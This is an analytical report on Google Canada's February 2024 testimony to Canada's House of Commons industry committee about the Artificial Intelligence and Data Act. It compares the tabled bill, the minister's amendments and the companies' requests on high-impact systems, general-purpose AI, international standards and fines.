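# Google Canada's February 2024 testimony on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

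## The bill, the minister's amendments and the hearing

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that combined two privacy statutes with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed law on AI systems in the private sector. On 7 February 2024, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee) questioned four large technology companies about the bill. Jeanette Patell, director of government affairs and public policy at Google Canada, spoke for Google. She supported having a law on AI but asked for changes to AIDA. Parliament never passed the bill, which was still in committee when the session ended in January 2025.

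When Patell spoke, there were in effect two versions of AIDA: the June 2022 text and a set of amendments that the responsible minister had sent to the committee ten weeks before the hearing. Much of what the companies said concerned the amendments.

### AIDA as tabled

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced the bill with the justice minister, David Lametti, on 16 June 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (2022). Part 1 was a new privacy statute for business, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal for personal information and data protection, and Part 3 was AIDA.

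The AI part fit poorly with the rest of the bill, and in November 2022 the Speaker of the House ruled that MPs would vote on it separately, according to OpenMedia's *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee*. MPs voted on 24 April 2023 at second reading, the stage at which the House approves a bill in principle. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists two results for that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The Speaker put the privacy parts to a vote first, according to openparliament.ca's *Bill C-27 Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2023), so the second result is almost certainly AIDA's. The whole bill then went to the industry committee, which would hear witnesses before voting on the text clause by clause.

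*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) compares the tabled text with the later changes. The tabled version covered anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as products and services controlled by the defence minister or the two main intelligence agencies.

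Most of the bill's duties applied to "high-impact systems". Whoever was responsible for one had to take measures against the risks of harm or biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister of any material harm. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant output that treats someone worse, without justification, on one of the grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act.

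The bill did not specify which systems were high-impact. It defined them as systems that met criteria set out in regulations, and nobody had written the regulations. During the second-reading debate, one MP called this a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?", according to openparliament.ca. The government answered that it would consult first and regulate afterwards. A 2023 companion paper put the law's start no earlier than 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Canada releases companion paper on Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). Until then, companies could not tell from AIDA whether its main duties applied to anything they made.

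### The minister's amendments

Champagne told the committee on 26 September 2023 that the government was prepared to amend the bill, and two days later the committee passed a motion asking for drafts. A letter in early October outlined the amendments. *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported that the letter named health care, policing, justice and employment among the uses AIDA would cover. The wording of the AIDA amendments did not arrive until 28 November, in a package from the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The package contained a letter from Champagne, the amendments and a commentary on them.

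By then the committee had held ten meetings on the bill. It had planned to leave AIDA until the end, but according to OpenMedia, many witnesses who wanted to discuss AIDA had already appeared and had split their time between the bill's privacy parts and the unfinished AI law.

Champagne gave two reasons for the changes. The first was that stakeholders and MPs had most consistently asked for more clarity. Hemmadi (2023) similarly reported, in *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms*, that industry and civil society had both called the bill too vague. The second was that delay would be harmful. Without AIDA, he wrote, AI systems would stay "unregulated in Canada for many more years", people would find it hard to trust them, and investors would find Canada less attractive.

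The minister's description, "unregulated", was too strong even by his own department's account. The commentary says that privacy and human rights law already covered the listed uses to some degree, and that Health Canada, the federal health department, already assessed medical devices containing AI. The department's narrower argument, that existing laws left gaps and that bias could have pervasive and hidden effects if companies did not look for it in advance, holds up better.

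The central change was a new definition. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule attached to the act. The schedule had seven classes:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and termination
2. decisions on whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and with what priority
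3. processing biometric information to identify people (other than to confirm an identity with the person's consent), or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, or deciding how prominently to present it
5. health care and emergency services, apart from most uses that already counted as medical devices
6. decisions by courts or administrative bodies about a party to their proceedings
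7. helping police and other peace officers with law enforcement

The department tied the employment and services classes to discrimination law. It justified the online content class by the cumulative influence of ranking and moderation on what people see and say, but conceded that bias there might do no immediate harm to anyone's health or livelihood. This class also named search engines, which include Google's best-known product. The classes for courts and police bound the companies that sold or ran such systems for those bodies, but not the bodies themselves, because AIDA still excluded government institutions.

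Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, but it had to consider how severe and widespread the adverse impacts might be, who would bear them, and whether another law already dealt with the use adequately. The department also said duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need very little mitigation. One of the main disputes at the hearing was whether the text ensured this.

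A second category had no counterpart in the tabled bill. A "general-purpose system" was an AI system designed for use, or designed to be adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including ones its developers had not thought of. ChatGPT was the obvious example, but the definition contained no minimum size or capability. Under proposed section 7, before a company first put such a system on the market, it would have had to:

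- adopt measures for the data used in development
- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against the risks and test those measures
- build in features for human oversight
- write a plain-language description of what the system can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
- make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise generated text, images, audio and video as the work of AI, with free software if necessary

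It would then have needed a qualified third party to assess its compliance with all of this. The proposed section on high-impact systems contains no such requirement, though regulations could have added one. On this point, a general-purpose chatbot would therefore have faced a stricter rule than a tool for screening job applicants.

Section 8 dealt with publishing the description. Section 8.1 treated a system as new if a change altered its risks or weakened its safeguards. Section 8.2 required whoever ran the system to keep managing its risks and to have humans oversee it. If its use had caused serious harm, or the safeguards against serious harm had failed, the operator had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop the system until better measures were in place. Section 12 required a written accountability framework for both general-purpose and high-impact systems, covering staff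 roles, training, data and risk management. A company could take its size and the system's risks into account when writing the framework.

The amendments also divided responsibility for high-impact systems among three groups. The tabled bill had treated everyone from designer to operator as a "person responsible". Hemmadi reported that AI sellers such as Cohere and IBM objected that they do not control what customers do with their models. Under the amendments, a company that supplied a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system was responsible for the data, measures against biased output and a "model card", a standard sheet of information about the model. The company that put the finished system on the market had to assess its impacts, mitigate and test for risks, show that it worked reliably and write a manual. The operator was responsible for human oversight, user feedback,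 a public description and the response to serious harm.

The division of duties was not absolute. A company that built someone else's model into its product would have had to make sure that the model met the standard, even if AIDA had never applied to the model's maker. An operator with reasonable grounds to believe that the provider had skipped a step would have had to ensure that it was done. This could have been a significant burden for a small business running a system it had bought, but without some such rule, the duties could have failed to cover an imported model at all.

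Other amendments narrowed AIDA. The tabled text regulated the design and development of AI systems as activities in their own right. Proposed section 5.1 limited the law to systems and models made available or operated in international or interprovincial trade. Companies would not have had to demonstrate compliance during research and development, a change that Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) describes as bringing AIDA into line with the European Union's AI Act. But they would still have had to complete the assessments and tests before launch, so they would have done most of that work during development anyway.

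The government also dropped a duty concerning anonymized data and the duty on companies to assess whether their own systems were high-impact. Gowling WLG had noted the removal of the self-assessment duty in the October outline. A weaker form of self-assessment remained, since the Commissioner could order a company to provide its view of how the law classified its system. Systems already on the market would have had a grace period, with its length set by regulation.

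The new definition of an AI system required that a system make inferences using a model, which Fasken thought closer to current understanding than the old catch-all list of techniques. But the definition also became broader, because it dropped the condition that the data relate to human activities. A new duty covered every AI system in commercial use, high-impact or not. If a person might reasonably mistake the system for a human, its operator had to make sure it disclosed that it was not one.

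The minister's amendments strengthened enforcement. As tabled, AIDA gave the enforcement powers to the minister, assisted by a Commissioner who was an official in the minister's department. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the department was supposed to both promote and police the AI industry. The amendments moved the investigative powers to the Commissioner, who would still sit inside the department. The minister kept the power to order a company to fix a problem or shut down a system.

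Under the original bill, the minister could order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, given reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to. Under the amendments, the Commissioner could conduct the audit directly on the same grounds. The Commissioner could enter business premises, use the computers there, copy data, remove material and test AI systems and models. The Commissioner could also do this remotely, but if a system was closed to the public, the owner or person in charge had to know. The Commissioner could also demand personal information and confidential business information.

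### The hearing of 7 February 2024

The session was the committee's 109th meeting of that Parliament. It started late because of a fault in the interpretation and ran for about two hours. Joël Lightbound, a Liberal MP, chaired it. Each company had five minutes for an opening statement before MPs from four parties took turns asking questions, according to the official transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). Nicole Foster appeared for Amazon Web Services, Rachel Curran for Meta, and Amanda Craig and John Weigelt for Microsoft.

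Google's other two witnesses, Will DeVries, a director on its privacy legal team, and Tulsee Doshi, a director of product management who led on responsible AI, appeared by video link. Patell tried to pass Doshi a question about detecting AI-generated images, but the sound failed. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) do not list her among those who answered questions. DeVries spoke about privacy and children's data, so Google's position on AIDA comes almost entirely from Patell.

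Her opening statement began with the privacy half of the bill, saying that Google supported modernizing Canada's privacy law but wanted clearer consent rules focused on the more consequential uses of data, and a single federal definition of a minor. On AIDA she quoted Google's chief executive: "AI is too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well." She mentioned the company's sites in Montreal and Toronto, its use of AI in search, translation and maps, its work on flood forecasting and breast cancer screening, and the AI principles it had followed since 2018. She said Google welcomed the government's effort to set guardrails and thought amendments could make the bill work. She argued that no single approach would fit every kind of AI, so the law should match its obligations to the size and likelihood of harm in each use, consider what would be lost if useful systems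 weren't built, and rely on international standards so that complying in Canada would also help companies comply elsewhere. She promised a written brief.

None of the four companies opposed regulation outright, and each asked for rules more closely matched to risk. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, established early on that the government had consulted none of them before it tabled the bill, though Patell said only that she knew of no consultation. All four had since given the government their views.

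Some MPs were skeptical of the companies' support for regulation. After the companies endorsed regulation in general, criticized this bill and suggested changing other statutes instead, Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether this was "a rather clever way of telling us that you don't want any regulation". Foster, of Amazon, denied it. Patell had no chance to reply, but she had already told the committee which definitions she would change and offered to send wording.

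Patell was less forthcoming about timing. When the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull asked whether Parliament needed to act quickly, as Champagne had urged, Curran said yes and Craig said quickly but deliberately. Patell cited the proverb about going fast alone or far together, and said that Canada should work with international partners to get it right.

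## Which systems the law should cover

Patell made general requests about scope in her opening statement, and under questioning she added two specific ones: a test of "material harm" and a set of factors for deciding when a system is high-impact. Her last answer on the subject combined most of these requests, according to the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. She said Parliament could name the uses it worried about, add factors to the definition of a high-impact system, set a threshold for harm, and let sector regulators apply the result. Google therefore did not object to a list of uses, but it wanted the law to apply a further test to the systems on that list.

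Patell had promised the committee specific amendments, but she gave no statutory wording in her answers. This account of Google's position on scope is based on that oral evidence, so how the company would have drafted the filter is partly guesswork.

Patell's opening request, that the law weigh what is lost by not using AI, is her vaguest. The minister's amendments did not require anyone to weigh a system's benefits, so she had identified a real omission. But she did not explain who should weigh them, or what should happen when a useful system is also risky. Breast cancer screening, one of her examples, is valuable partly because the stakes are high, and a bad screening system could do a lot of damage for the same reason.

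### The definition of harm

The Liberal MP Francesco Sorbara asked how to separate high-impact systems from low-impact ones. Curran, of Meta, was the first to propose a legal threshold of material harm, which she argued would catch most high-impact cases without anyone having to list them all. Patell echoed the other witnesses and said in particular that the definition of harm had "no calibration".

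The minister's amendments left that definition unchanged. Patell was right that it has no minimum, since "economic loss to an individual," read literally, covers the loss of a dollar.

But the definition of harm mattered less for scope than she suggested, because it did not decide which systems were high-impact. In the tabled text, future regulations would have decided that, and in the amended text the system's intended use did. The definition applied later, when a company had to mitigate "any risks of harm or biased output". Adding only the word "material" to it would not have removed any system from the schedule. Companies could have ignored small harms when planning their safeguards, but they would still have had to address biased output, which had its own definition, also without a threshold, and to assess "adverse impacts", which the amendments did not define. The department listed employment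 and services mainly because of discrimination, so a material harm test would probably have changed fairly little in those two classes.

Near the end of the hearing, Patell returned to the subject and said the bill already referred elsewhere to "significant or material harm", so consistent language might be enough to fix the problem. She was right about "material" in the June 2022 text. A company had to notify the minister if its high-impact system caused or was likely to cause material harm, and cabinet could define the term by regulation. The minister's amendments replaced both provisions, as the merged text from Austin and colleagues shows. Under the amendments, "serious harm" triggered the duties to report an incident and stop a system. The criminal offence of making a dangerous system available required "serious" physical or psychological harm, or "substantial" property damage or economic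 loss. "Significant" does not qualify harm anywhere in AIDA, though Patell may have been thinking of the privacy half of the bill.

Her wording was out of date, but AIDA did use a threshold in some places and not in others, perhaps deliberately. A company had to look for any risk of harm and reduce it, but had to report and shut down only when the harm was serious, so its duties were already somewhat proportionate. A single material harm test would have removed the duties that applied to lesser harms. Depending on how Parliament worded it, the test could also have missed harms that are small for each person but affect millions.

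Other witnesses had criticized the same definition as too narrow. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone told the committee that the definition needed another category, citing the harm to democracy in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, according to openparliament.ca. Another witness said the definition was too "individualized" to deal with systemic harm to communities, according to the same site.

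Garon, the Bloc Québécois MP, spoke right after Patell's first answer on harm and asked whether it wasn't normal for elected legislators to define high and low impact differently from the industry, since their roles differ. Foster, of Amazon, agreed that it was perfectly legitimate, but she worried that companies would spend limited resources on assessments they didn't need, some of which cost millions of dollars before any outside audit. Her point about cost is fair, but it doesn't settle who decides which harms are material. The tabled bill left that decision to cabinet, through regulation, and companies had already complained that the bill left too much to regulation.

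### Factors for "high impact"

Patell also proposed adding factors to the definition of a high-impact system, such as the severity and probability of harm, the scale of use and the nature of the harm. *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the 2023 paper in which the government explained how it meant to write the regulations, had included a very similar list. The minister's amendments then put a shorter list into proposed section 36.1, which governed changes to the schedule of uses.

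| Factor | Patell | Companion paper | Section 36.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability | Yes | Only as "evidence of risks" | Only as "risk" |
| Scale | Scale of use | Scale of use | Extent of the impacts |
| Nature of the harm | Yes | Health, safety, human rights; harms that have already occurred | Health, safety, human rights, economy, society |
| Who is affected | No | Economic or social imbalance, age | Social and economic circumstances |
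| Whether people can opt out | No | Yes | No |
| Coverage by other laws | No | Yes | Yes |

Patell offered her factors as examples, so the gaps in her column don't show that Google opposed the other factors. She also favoured a larger role for existing regulators, which is similar to the last row.

The factors in section 36.1 bound only cabinet. They did not classify any particular system, and a company could not have cited them to argue that its harmless product should be exempt. Patell wanted the factors in the definition, so that regulators could use them to decide what counted as high-impact.

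Some examples from the hearing suggest that the schedule needed a filter like this. Foster asked whether autocorrect would be high-impact if a police officer used it to fill out a traffic violation. The class for policing covered any AI system used to assist a peace officer in law enforcement duties, so read literally, it could include autocorrect. Weigelt, of Microsoft, described an insurer that used AI only for the simplest 10% of its claims and left the rest to people. The services class could well have covered those simple claims, and it did not distinguish them from contested ones.

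Other examples were weaker. Craig, also of Microsoft, said AIDA applied the same rules to a system that optimizes delivery routes as to one that approves mortgages. Hemmadi (2024) pointed out in *Tech giants to Ottawa* that logistics was not on the list. Craig later explained that she meant tools that might count as general-purpose systems. Perkins, the Conservative MP, worried about a seafood company in his riding that used AI to tell surf clams from scallops. He thought the system would become general-purpose if the company sold it to others. That seems wrong, because the definition covered only systems designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes. A shellfish sorter is not designed that way, although a general image-recognition system underneath it might be.

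The government responded to the charge that the law was too broad through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which said that low-risk uses within a class would need very little mitigation. This response has some merit, because a company whose system poses few risks has few to mitigate. The amendments also let regulations distinguish among categories of AI systems and required the AI and Data Commissioner to consider the nature and size of businesses.

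But the text had no exemption for low-risk uses. If police autocorrect was high-impact, its supplier would have had to assess its impacts, test its safeguards, write a manual and keep records before launch. Regulations could have made each step very light, but nobody had written them. Patell's criticism of the text holds up on this point, because most of the proportionality the department described was in its commentary and plans.

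Patell's proposed multi-factor test also had a drawback. A company can read the schedule and see fairly quickly that its recruitment software is on it, but it would find it much harder to predict how a regulator would combine severity, probability, scale and the nature of the harm. The list was meant to provide clarity, and Patell herself told the committee that Google was "looking for more clarity". Her test would have given up some of that clarity for flexibility, though guidance with worked examples might have recovered part of it.

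The schedule also drew objections from outside the technology industry. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include banks, insurers, retailers and manufacturers, wrote to the committee on 1 March with broad concerns about the amended definition of a high-impact system. It also objected to the word "services" in the second class. That objection seems reasonable, since the amendments did not define the word and much of commerce consists of deciding what to offer an individual and at what price.

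### Meta's case against the amendments

Meta, not Google, argued explicitly against the minister's amendments. Curran told the committee that AIDA in its original form was "quite good and quite workable", but she objected to the minister's additions, above all the class for online content and the duties for general-purpose systems.

She disputed that moderating or ranking posts was inherently high-risk, and said the government should address such risks in its pending online harms bill. Perkins asked whether the class was a back door to Bill C-11, the government's online streaming law. Curran said yes, though she wasn't sure it was deliberate. She feared that under onerous rules, regulators would decide what Canadians see. She told Garon that Meta would welcome government rules on misinformation if Parliament debated them openly.

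The duties only partly support her argument. They dealt with assessing and reducing the risks of harm and biased output, and none required a platform to show or remove a particular post. However, regulations about how to reduce those risks could have influenced ranking, and the amendments set few limits on what the regulations might contain, so her concern was reasonable as a prediction about regulation.

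Curran also said officials had described the class as a way to deal with misinformation. But in its written rationale for the class, the department discussed bias against minorities with distinctive ways of writing, moderation systems that confuse people describing violence with people promoting it, and feedback loops that could harm children. It raised disinformation in its section on general-purpose systems instead.

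The content class also had a precedent in the 2023 companion paper, which listed online recommendation systems among those of interest to the government because they could influence behaviour and emotion on a large scale. In November 2023, the government then proposed to settle in the statute itself whether the law would cover such systems. Under the original text, Meta could still have argued its case while officials drafted the regulations, which helps explain why Curran preferred that text.

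One of her examples of overreach was a Canadian company that uses an automated system to rank camping gear for its customers. The schedule referred to content on "an online communications platform", with search engines and social media as examples. An ordinary retailer's website is probably not such a platform. A large marketplace with reviews and seller messages would be harder to classify, and the amendments did not define the term.

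Curran's argument about general-purpose systems was stronger. She said the rules for them were not properly tailored to risk and looked more like those for truly high-impact systems. The two sets of duties were closely parallel, and only the general-purpose set included a compulsory third-party assessment. Craig and Foster made related objections, arguing that the same technology could be high-risk in one setting and low-risk in another.

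Patell did not mention the content class or the general-purpose duties. She said Google had shared its "concerns with the proposed text", which could refer to the bill, the amendments or both. Google had at least as much at stake as Meta, since the schedule listed search engines and Curran cited YouTube recommendations as something the class would cover. Google quite possibly agreed with Curran. Patell said in her opening that the company shared some of the concerns other witnesses had raised, but she never said that these two issues were among them.

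### Search ranking, a video interview and Gemini

Three systems illustrate how much the law's coverage depended on the choice of test. Under Google's test, as reconstructed from Patell's answers, a system is high-impact if its use is on the list and could cause material harm, judged by her four factors.

Under the tabled text, it was unclear whether the ranking of search results was high-impact. Google would have had to assess its own system against criteria that did not exist yet, though the companion paper had given a hint by identifying recommendation systems as being of interest. The amended text clearly covered ranking, because its content class included a search engine's "prioritization" of content, whatever the user was searching for. Google both supplies and runs its search engine, so it would have had the duties of both roles, including giving users a way to provide feedback. Proposed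 section 10.2 could have been the larger burden. It treated a high-impact system as new if a change could create different risks of harm or biased output, or make the safeguards less effective. Search companies adjust their ranking all the time, and they would have had to consider each time whether the assessment had to start again.

Google's own test gives no clear answer on whether the law should cover search. A poor ranking rarely does much damage to any one person, as the department had more or less conceded, which suggests search would be exempt under Patell's proposed material harm threshold. But she also proposed scale of use as a factor, and few systems have more users than Google search. The result would have depended on how a regulator weighed a small effect on each person against a very large number of people.

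The second example, from Foster, is a job interview over a video call, with software that detects a face and blurs the background. The tabled text again left the answer to regulations, although the companion paper's concern was systems that screen applicants, and this software does not screen them. The amended text covered AI used "in matters relating to determinations in respect of employment", including recruitment, and an interview certainly relates to recruitment. The software would probably still fall outside that class, because the definition depended on intended use and a general video-calling tool is intended for calls of any kind. The biometric class should not apply either, because blurring a background requires finding a face but not identifying whose it is. If the seller marketed the product for job interviews, the answer would be less certain.

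Google's test handles this case better because it would exempt background blur, which could hardly cause material harm, however the company advertised it. Software that scored applicants on their facial expressions would be high-impact because it could keep someone from getting a job. The amended text also covered the scoring software, under both the employment and the biometric classes. The two approaches differ only on background blur, which the amendments may have covered.

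Gemini, Google's generative AI tool, is the hardest of the three. Hemmadi reported that it launched in Canada the day after the hearing, about a year after it became available in most other countries. The tabled text had no category for it, so AIDA's main duties would have applied only if regulations made some use of it high-impact. Under the amendments it was plainly a general-purpose system, and proposed section 7 would have applied in full, including the third-party assessment. Because Gemini was already on the market, Google would have had a grace period. But a later version would have counted as a distinct system if it brought different risks, or if the published description of its capabilities was no longer accurate. Most significant updates to a chatbot would meet one of these conditions, so Google might have needed a new third-party assessment for each.

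If Google had intended Gemini for a high-impact purpose, such as screening job applicants, it would also have had to meet the duties for high-impact systems. The department expected most providers to avoid these additional duties by taking steps to prevent such uses.

Patell's approach would have attached duties to "specific applications". An employer's use of Gemini to rank applicants could qualify as high-impact, while its use to draft an email would not. This fits her principle of matching duties to harm, and it would have spared the makers of small, harmless general-purpose tools an expensive assessment. But it leaves unclear what Google itself should check before releasing the model, when nobody yet knows how people will use it. The department defended section 7 on these grounds, arguing that users of general-purpose systems are encouraged to find uses the developer did not anticipate,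 so the developer should assess the foreseeable uses before launch and the operator should keep monitoring afterwards. A threshold of size or capability might have met both concerns by exempting the small tools and keeping the pre-launch checks for systems like Gemini, but neither the amendments nor Patell's answers contained one.

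## International alignment, sector regulators and penalties

Google's other main request was that AIDA fit with other countries' rules, which Patell called "global interoperability". She recommended international standards, praised the British approach to regulation, and preferred a G7 code of conduct to Canada's own. She also said she knew of no other country with fines like AIDA's, but this point was mostly wrong.

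### International standards

According to the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Patell mentioned standards only in her opening statement, as an example of a widely accepted compliance tool. Foster, of Amazon, explained the idea more fully. Standards bodies write detailed procedures for designing and deploying AI systems. If Canada's regulations referred to those procedures instead of setting out their own, a company could do the work once and use it in every country that accepted the same standard. Foster expected several standards within months and thought Canada could pass a framework first, then refer to the standards as they appeared.

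The minister's amendments to AIDA left most of the detail to regulations, which could have referred to an international standard. But the merged text from Austin and colleagues contains no clause under which a company that meets such a standard is treated as complying with the law. Adding one would have been a modest change, and it was probably the easiest of Google's requests to grant.

International alignment would have helped smaller companies more than Google. Curran, of Meta, acknowledged that all four companies at the hearing could afford to meet a uniquely strict Canadian rule, though she said some products might not launch in Canada. A small Canadian firm that wants to sell abroad would find it much harder to comply with two sets of rules.

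Perkins asked how Canada could be interoperable with countries that had no AI legislation. Curran answered that the original bill would have let Canada settle the details later, through regulations, once its peers had finished their discussions at the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the follow-up to Britain's AI safety summit. The minister's amendments took a position on all of those issues immediately. Foster suggested relying on the standards bodies. Both answers would leave details out of the law itself, and Perkins had already complained that the original bill left everything to regulation except the penalties.

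No comparable foreign law was in force for Canada to copy, as Perkins said, but the European Union was close to having one. Its negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI Act in December 2023. On 2 February 2024, five days before the hearing, the Council of the EU updated its press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), with a link to the final compromise text. Curran told the committee that the EU law lacked the support of countries like France, but the member states' ambassadors had already approved it unanimously.

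Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said that several of the amendments would bring AIDA closer to the EU's AI Act. These included the rules for substantially modified systems and the accountability framework, which the department compared to the EU's requirement for a quality management system. But Champagne sent the amendments on 28 November, before the EU had agreed on the text of its act, so the department was aligning AIDA with a draft.

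The department modelled its new wording for the definition of an AI system on the OECD's, and the EU negotiators did the same, according to eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*. The Canadian and EU definitions are therefore fairly well aligned.

Other parts of AIDA were further from the EU's law. Craig, of Microsoft, said the law firm Osler had found 11 examples of Canada going further than the EU, though she didn't list them at the hearing. One difference came up at the end, when Perkins asked whether the government should be able to regulate models by computing power. Weigelt, also of Microsoft, noted that the EU had adopted such a metric, but he preferred to look at what models can do. AIDA used neither test for its general-purpose duties. In October 2024, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was still telling its minister, in a *Question Period Note* (2024), that AIDA was "designed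 to be interoperable" with laws such as the EU's. That was fair for the definitions but much less so for the general-purpose duties.

The EU has since had trouble with the method Patell recommended. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with obligations starting in stages, but an amending law in July 2026 postponed those for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that this was partly because companies needed the technical standards before the obligations began. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

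This partly supports Patell, since the EU evidently agreed that companies need standards to comply. But it also shows that a government relying on standards has to wait for the people who write them, and Foster's "next few months" was too optimistic, at least for the standards Europe needed.

Since 2 December 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to meet the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, even for systems that were on the market before August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. AIDA's proposed section 7 would have put a similar duty on Google for Gemini.

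### Sector regulators and the British model

Late in the hearing, Foster suggested that Health Canada and OSFI, the federal banking supervisor, could deal with AI in their own fields. Patell said this was consistent with the United Kingdom's approach, which "leans into the existing expertise" of sector regulators, and that Canada could learn from it. She said these regulators know the companies, the risks and which questions to ask.

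This was a fair description of British policy in February 2024. Foster added, as Patell had not, that Britain also expected to need a backstop law but wanted to see where the gaps were first. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill, so anyone who had wanted Canada to follow Britain had recommended an unfinished approach.

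Patell's proposal was milder than the British one. She wanted Parliament to pass an amended AIDA and then "enable and empower" the sector regulators to apply it. Foster was more skeptical and called a single law for every sector "a bit of a fool's errand".

The minister's amendments gave sector regulators a supporting role. As tabled, AIDA let the minister share information with the federal privacy, human rights, competition and telecommunications authorities and with some provincial bodies, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken or was likely to break a law they enforced. The amendments added OSFI, two other financial agencies and the ministers of health and transport, and seem to have required only that the information might be relevant to their work. Most of these bodies could also send information back. The AI and Data Commissioner could make arrangements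 to help them do their own jobs.

Sector regulators could not have enforced AIDA. A bank that used AI to approve mortgages would have dealt with OSFI under banking law and with the Commissioner under AIDA. Under Patell's plan, it would presumably have dealt with OSFI for both, which would have been simpler for the bank and made better use of people who understand lending.

The plan works less well where no sector regulator exists. Every industry uses hiring software, and human rights commissions mostly act after someone complains. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to any one sector either. Patell did not say which existing regulator should oversee search ranking or Gemini, and it is hard to name an obvious fit. Without a central authority, Google's best-known products might have had less supervision than a bank's mortgage software.

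Garon doubted that the existing regulators were ready. He asked whether Health Canada, which he said sometimes has trouble regulating medication, had the expertise, and whether the Chief Electoral Officer could acquire it before an election expected within about a year. Foster replied that existing regulators could act sooner than the government could pass AIDA, write the regulations and build its own expertise. That is plausible for Health Canada, because it already assessed medical devices containing AI, but she gave no evidence that the Chief Electoral Officer could act sooner.

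### Speed and the voluntary codes

Turnbull asked about speed after the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio testified earlier that week that the benefits and risks of AI were both growing exponentially. Turnbull took this as a reason to pass the bill quickly. Foster answered that the law wouldn't much change how her company approached responsible AI and might divert resources from that work to compliance, though she said this was not a reason to avoid legislating. Turnbull took her to mean that the companies almost didn't need a law, and said MPs could "probably beg to differ".

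Patell answered with the proverb about going far together. In practice, that meant waiting, but she did not say for whom or for how long. Canada's partners were moving at very different speeds. The EU had a finished text, Britain was deliberately holding off, and the companies' commitments to the White House were voluntary, so the wait could have been a few months or many years. Brian Masse, of the New Democratic Party, thought that going without legislation could mean a gap of "upwards of five years".

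Canada did not have to choose entirely between speed and coordination. The EU passed its law first and postponed some of the duties when the standards weren't ready. Canada could have done much the same. AIDA let cabinet decide when the act would take effect, so Parliament could have passed the bill in 2024 and cabinet could have held it back until the standards or the partners caught up. A delay would not have fixed a bad definition, though, so Patell still had good reason to want the wording changed first.

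Turnbull then asked which of the companies had adopted the Canadian government's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, and none said it had. Foster said Amazon had aligned with the White House commitments. Curran said Meta had asked to join the Canadian code and was told it was only for Canadian companies. Craig and Patell said their companies were focusing on the G7, and Patell added that Canada was helping to develop the G7 code.

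Patell's preference for the G7 code makes sense for a company that operates in all seven countries. The Canadian government itself boasted of its leading part in the G7 discussions, so her preference was not a snub to Canada. But G7 leaders had already published their code in October 2023, and Patell did not say whether Google had committed to following it. Her focus on the G7 also did not explain why Google couldn't sign both that code and Canada's.

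Google has since partly followed through. The OECD opened a public reporting system for the G7 code in February 2025, and Google was among the companies that filed the first reports that spring. Companies describe their own practices in these reports, and no regulator can fine them for falling short of the code. In July 2025, Google also said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.

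The companies did not say they wanted voluntary codes in place of a law. When Garon asked Curran whether self-regulation could succeed, she said it wasn't the right approach. He later asked whether a company that set higher ethical standards than its competitors would lose profits or customers. Curran said no, because being a trusted brand was worth it, but added that there would be a cost if Canada's regulation went far beyond that of its peers. The two answers are compatible, since a company can choose its own standards but not those set by law. Still, they make it harder to argue that strict standards are in themselves a commercial burden.

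### AIDA's fines

Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked the witnesses whether any other AI legislation had fines like those in proposed section 40, which set them at up to 5% of a company's global revenue. None of the four companies could name any. Patell said Google was "not aware of anyone else taking that approach", and added that the test was "also a likelihood to contravene", which went beyond what the company usually saw.

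The witnesses missed a prominent example of a large fine. The deal reached two months earlier on the EU's AI Act provided for fines of up to 7% of global turnover, according to the opening summary of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU law was not yet in force, so the witnesses' answer was defensible if Vis meant only existing laws. But AIDA wasn't in force either, and the witnesses had been comparing it with the EU's rules all evening.

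AIDA had three kinds of penalty, and the 5% figure belonged to only one of them.

| Penalty | What it was for | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, administrative penalty (section 29) | Violations to be listed in regulations | To be set in regulations |
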